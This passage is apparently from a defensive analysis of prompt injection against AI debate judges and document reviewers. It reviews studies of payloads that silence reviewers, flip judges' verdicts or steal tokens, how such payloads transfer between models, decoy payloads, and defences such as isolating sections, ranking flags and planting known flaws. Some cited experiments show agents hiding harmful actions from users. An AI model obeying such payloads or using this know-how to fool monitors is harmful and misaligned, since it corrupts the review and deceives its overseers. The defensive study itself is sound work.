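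When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator instead, the attack succeeded in every case, whether it aimed at a wrong answer or an unauthorized action. This is unsurprising, since the orchestrator assigns the work and makes the final decision. In a document debate, the judge makes the final decision and therefore needs its own protection. The orchestrator's other work falls to the software that divides the report and passes on the debaters' messages. If that software uses an AI that reads the report, a payload may reach it too.

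### What agreement does to a lone flag

A consensus debate can discard a correct report even without an attacker. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven different models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds in which they saw one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

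Before the debate, about two thirds of the group's wrong decisions had at least one dissenting model. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Asking the models to reconsider, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of the rise in agreement, so good arguments were not the main reason for it. Shu recommends checking the models' decisions before they reconsider or see one another's answers.

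Voting can also overrule a correct minority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks, and the outvoted minority was right in roughly one in four of the cases where they disagreed. A flag on section 212 doesn't need a majority, because the judge can open the section and check whether the limit is wrong, even if every other reader has called it sound. An operator who combined several reviews by majority vote would lose this advantage.

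Disagreement can also warn of errors during an attack. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) placed one compromised agent in a group of five and measured how much the agents disagreed and how often they changed their answers. Accuracy was far higher in the half of cases where the agents disagreed and wavered least, reaching 100% in some tests. This fits Shu's finding because the measure includes disagreement from the earliest answers, before the group has converged.

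The warning works only if the attack affects some agents and not others. If the injection in section 40 stops every agent from reporting problems, they will agree from the start that they have nothing to report, and the review would look especially reliable by this measure.

### CourtGuard: debating whether a text is an injection

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) uses a form of judged debate to detect injections. One AI, the prosecutor, argues that a text is a prompt injection, and another, the defender, argues that it is harmless. They write their arguments separately, so neither can answer the other. A third AI reads both arguments and gives the verdict. Wu and Maslowski compared this system with a direct detector, a single AI that classifies the text.

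The experiments used three small models that can run on a local computer. One test contained 5,000 attacks from a public competition on injections in email, and another contained 330 harmless texts with words that often appear in injections.

| Model | Attacks caught, direct | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | False alarms, direct | False alarms, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
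| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Averaged over the three models, the debate caught 38% of the attacks and the direct detector caught 58%. The debate reduced false alarms for Gemma and Llama and left them unchanged for Phi, the only model that caught more attacks with the debate. On another collection of attacks, CourtGuard caught fewer than the direct detector with all three models, although two of the paper's tables give different figures for the size of the gap.

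Wu and Maslowski attribute the lower number of false alarms to the judge having to consider both possibilities. A simpler explanation is that hearing a defence makes the judge more reluctant to convict, which lowers both false alarms and correct detections. A direct detector told to be more cautious might show the same pattern. Testing whether debate adds anything would require comparing the two systems at the same false-alarm rate.

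In the running example, an operator might check all 300 sections of the report with Gemma. If those sections resemble the test texts, the direct detector would catch the payload in section 40 about 96% of the time and raise about 124 false alarms. CourtGuard would catch it 74% of the time and raise about 79 false alarms. Both should raise fewer in practice, because ordinary sections contain fewer suspicious words than the harmless test texts. Even so, a judge with time for only three sections could not follow up every alarm.

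CourtGuard also has an easier task than a document reviewer. The operator gives it a short text to judge, so it does not have to search a long report, and a correct verdict would not locate the sabotage in section 212. Its three AIs all work directly on the suspicious text. Wu and Maslowski chose models they considered strong enough to resist injection, but they did not measure how many missed attacks were hijacks rather than failures to recognize a payload. They tested only fixed attacks, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the debate.

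### Training agents to hold their ground

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) showed that one malicious AI, taking part as an ordinary member, could use its arguments to lower three honest agents' accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 0.689 to 0.254. Three existing defences that filter or weigh the agents' messages raised accuracy only to between 0.323 and 0.461.

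Training the honest agents worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected moments from debates under attack and sampled several replies to each from the honest agents' model. They trained the model to prefer replies that kept the answer the agent had given when no attacker was present. The trained agents scored 0.713 without the attack and 0.688 under it. Against a different persuasive attacker, which had reduced untrained agents' score to 0.428, they scored 0.681.

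These results are strong against known attackers, but Ju and colleagues did not test an attacker that adapts to the trained agents. The training also teaches agents to resist other agents, whereas a payload in a document can act before the agents exchange any messages. If a payload in section 40 has already compromised a reviewer, the training might make that reviewer defend its mistaken verdict more firmly.

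Developers could adapt the same method to documents by having a reviewer read a report with and without a payload and training it to give the same flags both times. This would target the hijack itself, but Ju and colleagues did not test it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to put payloads into the document of a judged debate and count the missing flags. MADBench includes payloads in files but has no opposing sides. CourtGuard has them, but only to decide whether a given text is an injection. Ju and colleagues leave judged debates to future work.

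In such an experiment, the amplification factor for silencing should be about 1 if the opposing debater gains nothing by supplying a missing flag. The factor for false flags should be much lower. In the made-up payoffs used earlier, the judge accepts a false flag 40% of the time if nobody disputes it and 5% of the time if the opponent does, which gives a factor of 0.125. An experiment that measured only how often a claim misled the judge would therefore make debate look like a good defence, even if section 212 went unreported just as often as before.

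To measure how often flaws go unflagged, researchers would give documents with known flaws to both a single reviewer and a judged debate, with and without an injected payload. They would also vary whether the debaters choose their positions. They would measure the judge's verdict separately, because a judge can reach the right verdict by luck or by rejecting every document.

The number of documents needed depends on how often the payload works. In the running example, the flag rate would fall from 90% to 72%. Researchers would need roughly 70 documents with a payload and 70 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance threshold, by a standard approximation. If the payload worked only one time in 50, the rate would fall to 88.2%, and they would need about 4,700 documents in each group. Testing every document both with and without its payload would reduce these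 numbers, because differences in how hard the flaws are to find would largely cancel out.

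## Reporting a payload to the judge

Suppose the reviewer reads section 40, recognises the payload and ignores it. It now has to tell the judge, and quoting the text is the most convincing way to do it. But quoting it also exposes the judge to the payload, so an attacker who failed to hijack the reviewer gets another chance with the judge, who makes the decision. A paraphrase keeps the payload's wording from the judge, but then the judge can't check the reviewer's report against the document.

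A human judge will rarely obey a stray command addressed to an AI. An AI judge might, and how often depends on the model.

### How easily AI judges are swayed

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI judges and security, eight of which tested attacks on the judge itself. Most of the models in those eight are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer ones. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer that addressed the evaluator. The attack's success rate is the share of correct verdicts that the note reversed.

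| Judge | Models released | Type of payload | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 2023–2024 | Several, from simple to adaptive | 27–44% | Al Masoud and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 (open models) | 2024–2025 | Several, from simple to adaptive | 50–68% | Al Masoud and colleagues |
| Four open models, including Llama 3 8B | 2024 or earlier | Optimised by computer | 89–99% | Al Masoud and colleagues |
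| Committee of seven different models | 2025 or earlier | Several, from simple to adaptive | 10–19% at best | Al Masoud and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | Fixed note | 0.4–2.3% | Subramanian |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 2026 | Fixed note | 77.3% | Subramanian |

The payloads differ too much for the table to show a trend over time. The low rates for the large 2026 models are encouraging, but Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading and did not adapt the note to the judges' answers. The 77.3% rate may matter more for debate, where the judge may be a weak model.

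Two findings in the survey favour debate. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool than judges that scored one text alone, and attacks worked less well on mathematics and logic than on tasks such as translation. Neither advantage helps once a payload has taken over the judge. In the MADBench experiments, attacks on the orchestrator, which made the final decision, succeeded every time.

A judge that resists the payload could still harm the honest debater. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present, and Subramanian suggests this is because judges treated the note as evidence against the answer containing it. This suspicion helped because the note was always in the wrong answer. In a debate, an honest debater who quotes the payload puts it in their own speech, so the same suspicion would help their opponent, though nobody has tested this.

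### Four ways to report it

| Report | What a human judge can verify | What an AI judge can verify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | That the words are in the document, if the software shows the extracted text | The same, through an automatic text match | An AI judge follows the payload or holds it against the debater |
| Paraphrase | Nothing, without searching the document | Nothing, without searching the document | The debater invents a payload, or the opponent denies a real one |
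| Pointer to the location | What the page shows there | What the extracted text contains there | A human sees nothing unusual; an AI judge reads the whole payload |
| Quotation neutralised by a separate program | The original words and their location | The treated words and their location | The treatment fails, or the text persuades without giving an instruction |

Some monitoring systems already use verbatim quotation. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes one in which an AI has to copy out any injected instruction it finds. In a debate, a quotation tool like the one Khan and colleagues built would mark the quoted payload as verified. An AI judge might take this to mean that the words are true or that it should act on them.

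To avoid this, the judge has to distinguish a command from a report of one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes pairs of test cases in which nearly the same words are a user's instruction in one case and part of a web page to be summarised in the other. Warning the judge that the quoted passage is an injection may not be enough. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, concludes that a model that can detect an injection in isolation may still follow it during a task.

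If a debater paraphrases the payload, the judge has to trust the debater's account of it, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. AI judges may also be bad at discounting claims they can't check. In another of Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for each judge that generates text, including Opus 5.5.

A pointer works badly with hidden text, though it seems safer because it contains none of the payload. In Li and colleagues' experiment on AI paper reviewers, a person could see an ordinary copyright notice where the software extracted an instruction. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a similar case on the software-sharing site GitHub. A bug report for a Google project looked normal on the page, but the project's AI agents also received hidden text intended to steal an access token. A human judge sent to such a passage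 would conclude that the debater was wrong. An AI judge would receive the payload without the quotation marks and warning a debater could have put around it.

For a neutralised quotation, the debater gives only the passage's location. An ordinary program, which cannot follow instructions in the text, copies the passage from the extracted document and labels it as data. Nakibly and Babo prepared text for their AI classifiers similarly. They enclosed each hidden passage in markers, removed any imitation markers from it and told the classifiers never to follow instructions in it. A program could also show a human judge the full passage, including words that are invisible on the page.

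This treatment does little against persuasion. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested abstracts that had been rewritten without changing their scientific claims. The strongest version improved the AI's review about 38% of the time. If section 40 falsely states that a laboratory has certified every safety limit, the program will pass that statement on unchanged.

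### Two reports in the running example

In the running example, the reader resists the payload and correctly flags section 212 in 72 of 100 reviews. Suppose the reader also quotes the payload verbatim in the same speech, and the judge would otherwise accept all 72 flags. If the payload worked on the judge as often as Subramanian's note worked on Qwen3.5-4B, the judge would reject about 56 of them and accept 16. At the 2.3% rate for GPT-5.6, the judge would reject about two and accept 70.

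Now suppose the debater gives the location and a program neutralises the quotation, making the payload a tenth as effective (an invented figure). Qwen3.5-4B would then reject about six correct flags and accept 66.

With either kind of report, the judge could rule on section 212 before it receives anything from section 40. The quoted payload then couldn't affect any of the 72 correct flags, because the flag on the altered limit doesn't depend on the payload. The order also affects the debater's incentives. If quoting a payload often loses the debate, a debater trained to win will learn to leave it out, and the judge will never find out that someone tampered with the report.

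### What a discovered payload proves

A payload may show that someone tried to mislead an AI reader, but the document could still be sound. A qualified applicant might hide text in a résumé, and some researchers hid prompts in papers to protect themselves from harsh AI reviews. Even if the document has a flaw, the payload may not show where it is. A judge who confirms the payload in section 40 and picks the other two sections at random will almost certainly miss section 212. Finding a payload is therefore a better reason to change the procedure, for example by ordering a full review, than to decide that the report contains sabotage.

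A document's author may not have written the payload hidden in it. In 2025 the organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, condemned hidden prompts that request favourable reviews but accepted those that detect AI-written reviews, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers used the second kind themselves for the 2026 conference. In every submission they hid an instruction for an AI to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. This exposed 795 AI-assisted reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and the organisers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The rejected papers made up about 2% of submissions, so roughly 25,000 manuscripts contained a hidden prompt that their authors had not written.

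NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, did something similar in 2026, and at least one reviewer wrongly blamed a paper's authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found hidden prompts in a paper he was reviewing. He thought the authors had put them there, so he flagged and rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag after finding prompts in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this only helps reviewers who ask.

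An honest debater could make the same mistake, and its opponent might not be able to correct it, even though it would gain from doing so. Auer needed a second paper to discover his error, and a debate over one report has no second report to compare. The operator could instead compare the reviewed copy with the file the author submitted. This would have cleared the NeurIPS authors, since Sara Atito, who also reviewed for the conference, found the prompt in the version of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for review.

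Nakibly and Babo made a similar comparison on a large scale. GitHub projects often put hidden notes in the templates for new posts, and GitHub copies these notes into whatever a contributor writes. Of 13,141 posts flagged by AI classifiers, 60% contained only hidden text from a template. Without comparing the posts with the templates, Nakibly and Babo would have blamed the contributors for this text. After further checks by hand, 2,281 posts remained with hidden text meant for AI agents, and only 43 of them, about 2%, were attacks. Most of the others came from projects coordinating their own agents. The proportion could be very different in documents submitted for review, but the result shows that the meaning of hidden text depends heavily on where it is found.

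Innocent uses also give attackers an excuse. A saboteur could claim that the payload in section 40 was a test of the reviewer. When hidden text included an instruction to run commands, Nakibly and Babo did not accept the claim alone that it was a test, because an attacker could easily say the same.

### Documents that discuss injections

A report on AI security may quote payloads as examples. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for typical injection phrases and had 123 candidates after removing some obvious false matches. 116 of them were false alarms, including 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted payloads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed only 15,387 of 31,206 matches on web pages and warns that tutorials and news articles can contain the same phrases. An honest debater that flags such a passage has quoted it accurately but misunderstood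 its purpose. Its opponent can correct the mistake by quoting the surrounding sentences.

When the honest debater quotes a payload to report it, its speech can look like that of a debater who obeyed the injection. ICML's organisers faced this problem when they searched reviews for their planted phrases. A reviewer who reported the hidden prompt might repeat the phrases, just as an AI that obeyed it would, so the organisers checked every suspicious review by hand.

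An automatic filter in front of an AI judge could make the same error and block the honest debater's report. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of injection. Standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding such texts to the training data reduced this to 3–16% in applications included in that data. The experiment did not include debate speeches. If the operator's filter did block the report, the judge would not see the reviewer's warning, so the operator needs to tell the judge whenever the filter removes something.

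### Decoys

An attacker may want the reviewer to find a payload. If section 40 contains an obvious one, the honest debater reports it, the opponent argues it is harmless, and the debate ends before anyone mentions section 212. Cloudflare concluded from its test that obvious payloads are easy to find.

Both debaters may have reasons to keep arguing about the decoy. If the judge treats any payload as proof of sabotage, the honest debater can win with section 40 alone and doesn't need to look for the altered limit. If the judge wants an actual flaw, the opponent benefits from each turn spent on section 40, because fewer turns are left for the rest of the report. The opponent can even admit that the payload exists and dispute only what it proves.

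This is reasoning, since no published experiment appears to have tested decoy payloads in a debate. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tests RedHerring, a system that protects software by planting decoys in its code to distract AIs searching for vulnerabilities. Even when warned that there might be decoys, the searching AI confirmed 37.2% fewer real vulnerabilities than an equally warned AI searching code without them. The decoys took up about 30% of the text it generated. The warning itself also reduced the number of real vulnerabilities found in code without decoys.

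The experiment used one AI model, Qwen3.8-Flash, without an opponent. The experiment's decoys also differ from an obvious payload, which a debater can confirm by quoting a sentence. In a debate, the debaters would spend most of their time arguing about who wrote the payload and why. The operator could move that argument into a separate hearing with its own time limit, and require the honest debater to finish searching the report whatever the judge decides about section 40.

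## Several readers, separate sections and checks that reading took place

When a payload suppresses a flag, the judge and the opposing debater are unlikely to raise it themselves. An operator can add additional honest readers, who each read the report and send their flags to the judge. How much they help depends mainly on whether the payload in section 40 silences each reader independently or tends to silence them all at once.

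### Three readers instead of one

In the running example, one reader fails to flag section 212 with probability 0.28. If three readers' failures are independent, all three fail to flag it with probability 0.28³, or about 0.022.

Now suppose the payload silences either all three readers or none. With probability 0.2 it silences all three, and no flag appears. With probability 0.8 it has no effect, and the flaw goes unreported only if every reader overlooks it, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The total probability that the flaw goes unreported is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.201. If this case and the previous one each hold half the time, the probability is the average of the two, about 0.111.

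| Readers | Independent failures | All or none | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.101 |

If the readers fail together, adding more of them doesn't bring the figure below 0.2. The table assumes that one flag is enough and that every reader has the same chance of falling silent. It also assumes that undisturbed readers miss the flaw independently, which is optimistic because a subtle flaw is hard for all of them to spot.

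An operator can tell which column is closest by measuring how often a payload that silences one reader also silences another. The rate would be 20% for independent failures, 100% for all or none, and 60% for the mixture (both readers fall silent with probability 0.12, and 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6).

### How often one payload works on several models

Nobody appears to have measured this for missing flags, but several experiments have for other effects of injections. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same 630 combinations of a web task and a payload meant to make the model click a button or link to the attacker's site. GPT-5 was hijacked least often, at 13%. The table shows what a second model would add to GPT-5. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

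| Second model | Released | Hijacked overall | Hijacked when GPT-5 was | Both hijacked | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 20% | 90% | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 43% | 89% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 27% | 81% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 30% | 79% | 10.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17% | 74% | 9.4% | 2.1% |

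Adding Claude to GPT-5 would therefore have reduced complete failures only from 12.7% to 11.4%. If the two models had failed independently, the rate would have dropped to 2.6%. Choosing a different developer didn't help either. GPT-OSS-120B is also from OpenAI, but its failures overlapped with GPT-5's less than Claude's did.

Some of this overlap comes from the tasks. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button, and buttons worked better than links on every model. The overlap is still a problem for an operator, because every reader of a report sees the same payload, and a saboteur will prefer a kind of attack that works on many models.

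The overlap was also lopsided. Only 26% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on GPT-5. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found the same pattern in a public competition with 464 participants. In one scenario, which comes close to silencing, a payload in a marketing email is meant to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, mostly from 2025. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

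An attacker who can test a payload against the strongest reader will thus often defeat the weaker ones too. Payloads developed only on weak models may fail against stronger ones. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that payloads automatically optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Some attacks work widely with very little adjustment. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, 63 nearly identical attacks between them succeeded against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar clusters from an earlier competition. Participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against another, which may exaggerate the overlap.

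A transfer rate also means little unless we know how often the second model fails anyway. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that up to 62.6% of attacks on AI judges transferred between open models, which is close to the 60% in the mixed case above. But attacks on one of those models, Gemma 3 4B, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, so the transfer rate could be similar even if the models failed independently.

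The results on AI reviewers of scientific papers are more favourable to mixing models. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested payloads from real manuscripts. One raised DeepSeek's average score by 2.80 points out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.91, but GPT-5's by only 0.20. A panel of these three would have included one reader that the payload barely affected. The results were less reassuring for payloads revised against a particular model. Those developed on GPT-5 raised the other two models' scores by more than two points, though those developed on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15.

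### Different instructions, formats and repeat runs

There is less evidence on whether an operator can get several independent readers from one model by varying its instructions. Korgul and colleagues compared tasks that named the part of a profile to check with tasks that did not. On three open models, naming the part lowered the success rate of a payload in the recommendations from 29% to 20%, but raised that of a payload in the "About" text from 52% to 59%. Instructions can change how often a payload works, but these figures don't show whether the same payloads work under both sets of instructions.

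Shuffling the sections may not help a reader that sees the whole report before answering. Zhou and colleagues tested the same payload at the start, middle and end of papers, and Gemini's average score was between 8.9 and 9.0 for each position, compared with 7.0 without the payload.

Changing the file format helps mainly against hidden text. Korgul and colleagues, whose payloads were visible on the page, found that attack success rates hardly differed whether models received a screenshot, the page's code or a structured outline. Zhou and colleagues point out that a hidden payload would not reach a reader that receives images of the pages.

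Suppose two of the three readers receive extracted text and the third receives page images. If the payload is invisible and silences both text readers or neither, the probability that all three miss section 212 is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) × 0.1, or about 0.021, compared with 0.201 for three text readers. Replacing one text reader with an image reader would therefore remove about nine tenths of the cases in which all three miss the section, provided it reads images as well as the others read text. The image reader might add no protection against a visible payload.

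Running the same model again also provides some independence, because its answers vary. Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### Reading each section in isolation

More readers do little good if all of them read section 40. The operator can instead arrange for the reader of section 212 never to see it:

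1. An ordinary program divides the report into its 300 sections.
2. It sends each section to a fresh reader, a new run of the model with the operator's instructions and no memory of any other section.
3. Each reader fills in a fixed form stating whether the section contains a problem and which words show it.
4. A program combines the forms by a rule set in advance, such as "list every section with a flag".
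5. The honest debater takes the list to the judge.

The idea comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from passages fetched from a database or the web. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and a secure procedure combines the answers.

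Their guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages, and the nine clean ones produce six votes for answer A and three for answer B. The attacker can raise B to at most four votes, so A still wins. In general, the attacker can't change the result if the winner's lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones. This holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the model and the defence.

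Free-text answers need another method, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so an attacker who controls one passage can raise any keyword's count by only one. The model then answers again using only the frequent keywords.

The guarantee covers only questions where the clean passages agree strongly enough. Using two small models from 2023, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions when one of ten passages was corrupted, but to none when five were. In tests with actual injections, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 66–100% of the time without the defence and at most 15% with it.

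RobustRAG's isolation carries over to document review, but its voting does not. The payload in section 40 cannot affect the answer from the reader of section 212, because that reader receives the same input whatever section 40 contains. Voting relies on several passages containing the same answer, but the altered limit is only in section 212, so the readers of the other 299 sections cannot confirm it.

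This holds for any wording of the payload if the program that divides the report keeps the sections apart, the readers share no memory, and the combining rule never discards a flag because of what another section's reader wrote. In the running example, one isolated reader per section would miss the flaw 10% of the time, compared with 20.1% for three readers of the whole report that fail together.

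### Later results on isolation

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a RobustRAG-style defence against a single planted document. Isolation reduced the attack's success on all three question sets, but the attack still worked 43%, 39% and 20% of the time, possibly because too few clean passages contained the answer to outvote the planted one.

Other defences try to pick out the bad passages. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports better results than RobustRAG in every setting it tested. On one set of questions, with ten times as many planted passages as clean ones, the attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for documents that contradict one another. When an attacker adapted the top-ranked document to evade this check, the document's chance of getting through rose from 61% to 72%, though the adapted version did less harm. *PRA-RAG*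 (2026) combines many small samples of the retrieved texts, so that most samples contain few poisoned texts.

These methods suit questions that many sources can answer. In document review, a program that removes passages that contradict the rest of the document might remove section 212 before anyone reads it.

### What isolation costs

Isolation does not protect against a payload in section 212 itself, because the reader then sees the payload and the altered limit together, and the chance of a miss returns to 0.28. A saboteur who wrote section 212 and knows how the operator reads reports would put the payload there. Isolation is most useful against someone who could write only in another section, or who expected one AI to read the whole file.

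Isolating sections also removes context. Section 212 may look sound until a reader compares its limit with the test results in section 95. Under attack, one reader of the whole report flags the flaw 72% of the time, so isolation is worse if a reader who sees only section 212 would flag it less often. Giving each reader several neighbouring sections restores some context. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, grouping passages in threes removed a seven-point loss of accuracy, but the guarantee covered fewer questions. Groups of ten neighbouring sections would still separate section 40 from section 212.

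Grouping neighbouring sections doesn't help if the sabotage is split between two distant sections that are each harmless alone. Checking every pair would take 44,850 readings. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine several passages to future work and suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. For a report, isolated readers could copy out every limit and test result, and a program could compare the numbers. A payload in section 95 could still falsify that section's entries, but it couldn't change those from section 212.

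An operator could also add a reader of the whole report alongside the isolated section readers. If the whole-report reader and the reader of section 212 fail independently, the probability that both miss a flaw confined to that section is 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028. Only the whole-report reader could catch a flaw spread over several sections.

The step that combines the reports also needs protection. If each reader writes a free-text report and another AI summarises all 300, a hijacked reader of section 40 can copy the payload into its report. The summarising AI then reads the payload alongside the flag on section 212 and may drop that flag. Having readers fill in a form with fixed fields prevents this if a program, not an AI, handles the quoted words. The program should also let each reader flag only its own section, so that a hijacked reader can add at most one false flag.

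The extra computation is moderate. RobustRAG made ten calls but took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, because each call handled a single passage.

### Any flag or a majority

When several readers cover the same section, the operator has to decide how many must flag it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, recommends having several AI agents with different models and prompts review code, and approving it only if they all agree. A single objection therefore blocks approval. Monperrus offers no experiment on this, and warns that a model family may have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it.

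A majority vote discards correct flags more often than a rule that accepts a single flag. If three independent readers each flag section 212 with probability 0.72, at least two flag it with probability 0.81, so a majority vote leaves 19% of the flaws unreported, compared with 2.2% when one flag is enough. If the payload silences either all the readers or none, the majority vote misses 22.2% and the single-flag rule 20.1%, so the choice of rule has little effect on how many flaws are missed.

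The advantage of a majority is fewer false alarms. Suppose each reader wrongly flags 1% of the 299 harmless sections, an invented figure, and that these errors are independent and unaffected by the payload. Under "any flag counts", the judge receives about nine false flags per report. Under a majority vote, there is about one in every eleven reports. Since the judge can open only three sections, this makes a large difference:

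| Rule for three readers | Judge opens section 212, independent failures | Judge opens section 212, all or none |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag counts, random order | 33% | 27% |
| At least two flags | 81% | 78% |
| Any flag counts, most-flagged sections first | 87% | 78% |

The last rule keeps every flag and ranks them by how many readers raised them. Section 212 goes to the top in the 81% of reviews where two or three independent readers flag it. In another 17%, only one reader flags it, and it then has about a one-in-three chance against the other single flags. A judge with more time could also check the single flags, which a majority vote would have deleted. The ranking also limits the damage if a payload makes one reader flag dozens of harmless sections, but if the payload misdirects all three readers in the same way, the false flags go to the top.

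When Maloyan had a committee of seven different models decide by majority vote, attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% against Gemma 3 4B alone. Maloyan credits the mix of models, but Gemma was the most vulnerable of the open models tested, so some of the gain may come from adding models that are harder to fool. The usual mathematical argument for majority voting, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that members err independently and that each is right more than half the time, and a payload that works on most of the committee breaks both conditions.

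### Planting flaws with known answers

An operator can test whether a reader is still reporting problems by adding flaws to a working copy of the suspect report and keeping a private list of them. A clean test document is not enough, because a reader may do well on it and still stop reporting problems when it reaches the payload in, say, section 40 of the suspect report.

Suppose the operator plants 20 flaws and the reader flags 18. The best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but with only 20 flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The estimate applies to the real flaw only if the planted ones are about as hard to find.

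The reader flagged at least one of the 20, so the payload hasn't silenced it completely. The chance that it misses section 212 therefore falls from 28% to 10%, the same as for an undisturbed reader.

That conclusion fails if the payload suppresses reports about only one topic, such as safety limits. An affected reader would report planted errors in dates, costs and chemical names as usual. The same score of 18 out of 20 can then mean very different things, as the table shows. The table again uses a probability of 0.2 that the payload works and 0.9 that an unaffected reader finds each flaw.

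| Planted flaws about safety limits | How many the reader found | Chance that the payload has silenced the topic | Chance of missing section 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 28% |
| Two | Both | 0% | 10% |
| Two | One | 0% | 10% |
| Two | Neither | 96% | 97% |

In the last row, a silenced reader always misses both flaws, while an undisturbed reader misses both with probability 0.01. The chance that a reader who missed both was silenced is therefore 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 96%. If none of the planted flaws concerns safety limits, the test provides no evidence about that topic.

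The operator should therefore check which flaws the reader missed and plant several on every topic that matters. With three flaws on a topic, a reader unaffected by an injection would miss all of them only once in 1,000 tests. A payload that names section 212 is harder to catch, because only a planted flaw in that section would reveal it. When readers work in isolation, a planted flaw likewise tests only the reader that receives it.

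Planted flaws have to resemble real ones, or a reader may report the obvious fakes and leave out the sabotage. The operator also has to remove all the planted flaws from the list of flags before the judge reviews it.

### Evidence from every section and random re-reading

A reader's statement that it has read everything is weak evidence that it did. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a successful attack usually had to cause a harmful action and stay hidden from the user. When a model took the harmful action, its final message also passed the competition's checks about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

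The operator can ask the reader for output that a program can check, such as every numerical limit in each section, with the sentence that contains it. The program confirms that the sentences are in the report and lists any section without an entry. If the program finds limits that the reader left out, the operator knows where to look again.

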